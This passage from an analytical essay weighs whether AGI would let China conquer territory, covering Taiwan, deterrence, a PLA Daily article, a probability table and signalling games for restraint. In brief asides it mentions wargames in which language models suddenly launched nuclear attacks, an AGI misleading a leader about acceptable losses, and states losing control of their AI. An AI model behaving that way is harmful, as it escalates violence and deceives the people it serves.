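A Chinese attack on Taiwan would therefore be poor evidence that China wanted to conquer the world. Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, has argued that if China subdued Taiwan, it "could then lift its gaze to targets farther afield", such as the Philippines and Vietnam. Holding Taiwan would make it easier to attack those countries, because China could base ships and aircraft on the island. But Colby's argument also depends on China having a reason to attack them, which holding Taiwan would not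 provide.

China's list of lost territories could also grow. *China's Historical Statecraft* argues that political leaders create the idea that a piece of land is indivisible. It compares Taiwan and the South China Sea with Bolshoy Ussuriysky, a river island on the Russian border that China agreed to split with Russia in 2004. If leaders can give up a claim to one "lost territory", they can also make a new claim elsewhere.

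#### The chip factories

AGI might not give China a stronger reason to invade Taiwan for its chip factories, because the factories could stop working once captured. They are fragile, and they depend on machines, spare parts and chemicals from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

China might still benefit if nobody could use Taiwan's chip factories. American export controls already deny it many of Taiwan's best chips, so destroying the factories would hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones. This motive for attacking would be strongest if China believed it was losing a race to a decisive AGI, and would mostly disappear once China had won. But the chips also give the United States and its allies a stronger reason to defend Taiwan, which may have made Beijing more cautious.

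### What AGI would change about conquest

AGI could make it easier to take and hold territory. An army of machines would spare the attacker's soldiers, and automated surveillance would help control an occupied population. Past empires needed local officials and police who might change sides, but a conqueror with AGI might not need them.

It is less clear whether AGI would also make battles easier to win. In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, James Fearon guesses that it would favour the defender. Better sensors and more accurate weapons help both sides, but the attacker has to cross open ground, or in Taiwan's case open water. Drones have helped both an attacker, Azerbaijan, to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and a defender, Ukraine, to stop Russian advances. Fearon thinks China could gain from getting AGI first if it helped China to disable American forces at the start of an attack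 on Taiwan.

AGI might make conquest less valuable. Land used to be valuable largely because of the people who worked it, and AGI could do much of their work. Faster growth at home would also make conquest less attractive. Suppose an economy grows by 5% a year and its government considers annexing a neighbour a tenth of its size, which would probably require a war. Annexation would add about as much to the economy as two years of growth. If AGI raised growth to 30% a year, annexation would add only as much as a little over four months of growth.

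Conquest would make more economic sense if energy, minerals or space for solar panels eventually limit growth, because land would then become scarce again. But China would have little reason to seize land soon. It has large deserts, adds power stations faster than any other country, and can buy minerals for less than it would cost to conquer them. Greed is therefore a weak motive for conquest in the early years of AGI. Growth would do much less to reduce fear of a rival and national pride, but these motives apply more to Taiwan than to Brazil.

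### Could AGI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Before nuclear weapons, an attacker had to defeat a country's army before it could destroy its cities. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons protect weak states as well as strong ones because they removed this requirement. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% as many people as the United States and 2% as many as China, yet neither country could safely invade it. An AGI that made China ten times richer would not change that, because a country with a few surviving warheads can still destroy an invader's cities.

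To escape nuclear retaliation, China would need either to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or to stop nearly every one the rival launched. Fearon doubts that AGI could do either.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. Even a superintelligence would have difficulty estimating its chance of success. The defender could make the task harder by using decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or moving its forces at random, which an AGI couldn't predict.

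A perfect defence looks harder still. An enemy who cannot get missiles through could hide bombs in a rival's cities in advance, bringing them in by drug-smuggling routes, or deliver them by underwater drone. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

Fearon accepts that AGI could overturn all this if it could control the minds of a country's leaders or officers. But he thinks nothing useful can be said about policy if people may give AGI whatever powers they imagine.

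People who expect a decisive advantage, such as Aschenbrenner, have two good replies. First, countermeasures take time. Fearon assumes that a threatened state would notice the danger and respond, but it might not manage to if AGI compressed decades of military progress into a few years. Second, the attacker may not need a perfect strike. An AGI might persuade a leader that the expected losses were acceptable, whether or not they were. Fearon's argument about testing implies that a sane leader is unlikely to attack, but a mistaken leader still might.

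His case is strong for the United States, Russia, India and other nuclear powers. It applies much less to Vietnam, Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines, which have no nuclear weapons. The last three rely on American help. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more will accept a greater risk of nuclear war. China probably cares more about Taiwan than the United States does. AGI could therefore leave American territory as safe as before while making American promises to protect other places less believable.

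### A Chinese military view of AGI

On 21 January 2025 the army's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, published "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI", an article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng. Both work at China's National Defense University, which trains the most senior commanders. Hu was a major general and led the design of the army's first large computer wargaming system. The Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous, but they write it out once and then use the English letters "AGI", so they almost certainly mean AI at human level or above.

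Rong and Hu expect AGI to change war much more than cyberweapons did, because it would speed up science as well as improve existing weapons. They think AGI would favour the attacker, the opposite of Fearon's guess. If so, a state's best defence might be to strike first, which would create new security dilemmas. They also write that AGI might reduce wars caused by miscalculation, but could make leaders overconfident and tempt them into desperate gambles.

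Rong and Hu don't propose any conquests or name any territory in the article. Much of it is about keeping AI under human control, which they insist is necessary. They ask whether anyone should let a machine decide when to fire, and they mention wargames in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks. They end by urging readers to learn to work with AGI and to guard against an enemy using it in a surprise attack.

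The article shows that senior military thinkers in China were taking AGI seriously by early 2025, and that the army was willing to let its officers read about it, but it is very weak evidence of what the army plans. It appeared on page 7, in a section for debate, and raises more questions than it answers. Takagi's study showed that the newspaper can print hundreds of articles on military theory in a year, and this one doesn't seem to have led to a series of others.

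### Four conditions for conquest

To use AGI to conquer a nuclear-armed country, or one that such a country would defend at any cost, China would have to get AGI first, keep its lead long enough to use it, overcome nuclear deterrence, and have leaders who choose conquest. The table gives invented probabilities for two people who disagree. Each is the probability that a condition is met, given that the earlier ones have been.

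| Condition | What people disagree about | Doubter | Worrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| China gets AGI first | Whether it is trying, and whether it can overcome its shortage of chips | 20% | 40% |
| The lead lasts | Whether AI improves itself quickly, and how fast methods leak | 30% | 70% |
| It overcomes deterrence | Whether rivals can respond in time | 10% | 60% |
| Leaders choose conquest | Whether past restraint came from limited aims or from weakness | 10% | 50% |
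| All four | | 0.06% | 8.4% |

The worrier's total is 140 times the doubter's, although they are never more than 50 percentage points apart on any one condition. Arguments about China's intentions affect only the last row. If the doubter convinced the worrier about deterrence alone, the worrier's total would fall from 8.4% to 1.4%. Agreement on China's intentions alone would lower it to about 1.7%. Debates about the AI race spend far more time on China's intentions than on deterrence, although the two affect the total about equally.

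Multiplying the probabilities of these conditions can also mislead. Some of the conditions tend to occur together, since an AI that improved itself very fast would make both a lasting lead and a successful disarming strike more likely. And the result covers only one route to one bad outcome. China might dominate other countries without fighting, or either country might lose control of its AI. A small chance of conquest can still justify precautions if the harm would be great enough, but it isn't a reason to treat conquest as the expected result of losing the race.

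The first three conditions matter less for Taiwan, because China could attack it without AGI and Taiwan has no nuclear weapons of its own. Someone could consistently think that an attack on Taiwan is quite likely and that the conquest of Australia is almost impossible.

### The same question about the United States

A Chinese analyst applying the four conditions to the United States would start with a higher figure, because the United States leads in models and chips. Deterrence would be just as hard to overcome. If Fearon is right, the United States couldn't safely use AGI to conquer China, and would gain less from winning the race than its politicians suggest. If he is wrong, China has as much reason to fear an American victory as the United States has to fear a Chinese one.

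Assessing American intentions, the analyst would find that the United States has annexed little territory recently. But it helped overthrow governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, it invaded Iraq in 2003, and its president has repeatedly said he wants Greenland. Some Americans also openly hope that a lead in AI will end the Party's rule. To Beijing, the main danger would look like overthrow rather than annexation.

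American voters, courts and journalists can restrain a president, and China has nothing comparable. But they did not prevent the invasion of Iraq. An American who finds a Chinese analyst's fears of the United States absurd is probably relying on knowledge of American intentions that nobody in Beijing has. Chinese officials may likewise find American fears of China absurd.

### How a leading state could show restraint

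A state that expects to win and has no wish to conquer would like its rivals to know this, so that they don't attack while they still can. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a game from the study of war to show why this is hard. They write about the United States, but the same steps apply to any leader. In a version with Norland ahead and Sudria afraid, the game goes like this:

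1. Norland is either restrained or aggressive. It knows which, but Sudria can only estimate.
2. Norland sends a signal, which may cost it something.
3. Sudria decides whether to attack or wait.
4. If Sudria waits, Norland gains a decisive advantage and either uses it against Sudria or does not.

Suppose that each side would lose 20 in a war now and that peace is worth 0 to both. If Norland later crushed Sudria, Sudria would lose 100, while Norland would gain 50 if it were aggressive and nothing if it were restrained. Sudria should then attack if it thinks the chance that Norland is aggressive is above 20%, and it does, because it puts that chance at 30%.

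Norland could promise to leave Sudria alone. But both kinds of Norland would make that promise, so Sudria learns nothing from it and attacks.

Norland could instead give up something valuable immediately to show that it is serious. A restrained Norland would give up as much as 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive Norland would give up as much as 70, because it would avoid the war and also gain 50 later. An aggressive state would therefore accept any loss that a restrained one would, so the sacrifice can't show which kind of state Norland is. The same is true of losses that Norland is certain to bear later.

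A penalty works if it applies only when Norland attacks. A penalty of 60 would make attacking a losing choice even for an aggressive Norland, so Sudria could safely wait without knowing whether Norland was aggressive.

Patell and Guest see two difficulties with such penalties. AGI may make the prize much larger, and a penalty of 60 would not deter a state that expects to gain 500. Norland may also change, because new leaders take over or the old ones come to enjoy their power. The usual penalty for a broken promise is a lost reputation, which is unlikely to be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and foreign governments could do little to a state that had grown far stronger than all of them.

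#### Penalties that might work

One of their proposals is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control. It could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. Another is to build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, or that switch themselves off when they enter another country's airspace. A third is a system that would automatically shut down important American assets, such as military data centres, after an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a mild version of this, since United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to stop them.

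All three would be very hard to set up. An aggressive state might recover its chips by force, make a weapon falsely detect an attack, or secretly build other weapons without the restrictions. Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today.

They also suggest more modest steps. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand more say over first strikes and covert action, since presidents ordered air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 without its prior approval. None of these would be enough alone. But a real rival would be unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible, whether the leader would get one and whether it would use it. In the example, Norland only has to lower Sudria's estimate from 30% to just under 20%, and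 several weak signals together might do that.

China would find some of these steps harder than the United States would. It has no independent legislature that could block a first strike, so a Chinese law against one would reassure few people. Chips held abroad and limits built into weapons would work equally well for either country because they don't depend on anyone's good faith. Patell and Guest leave open how other states could use their ideas, and whether two rivals could make firmer commitments together than one could alone.

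### Evidence that should change an estimate

People who think China wants only a short, fixed list of territories should worry more if Beijing starts claiming new ones. Some Chinese commentators already question Japan's right to Okinawa, but the government has not claimed it. If the claim appeared in schoolbooks and official speeches, their view would be harder to defend. The same would be true if China took Taiwan and then threatened the Philippines over land it had never claimed. The capture of Taiwan alone should change their minds much less, because both sides of the debate already expect Beijing to want it.

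Someone who thinks China has only been waiting until it is strong enough to take territory should worry less if China gives up a claim while it is strong. A fair division of disputed islands with Vietnam or the Philippines would be good evidence against that view, especially if the Party faced no unrest at home, because neither weakness nor fear of rebellion could then explain the compromise.

Views on deterrence should depend on whether missile submarines can stay hidden. If a navy used AI to track another country's missile submarines continuously for months, and that country found no way to counter this, Fearon's argument would be much weaker. If decoys and quieter submarines made the submarines hard to track again within a year or two, even people who fear Chinese intentions should think conquest less likely.
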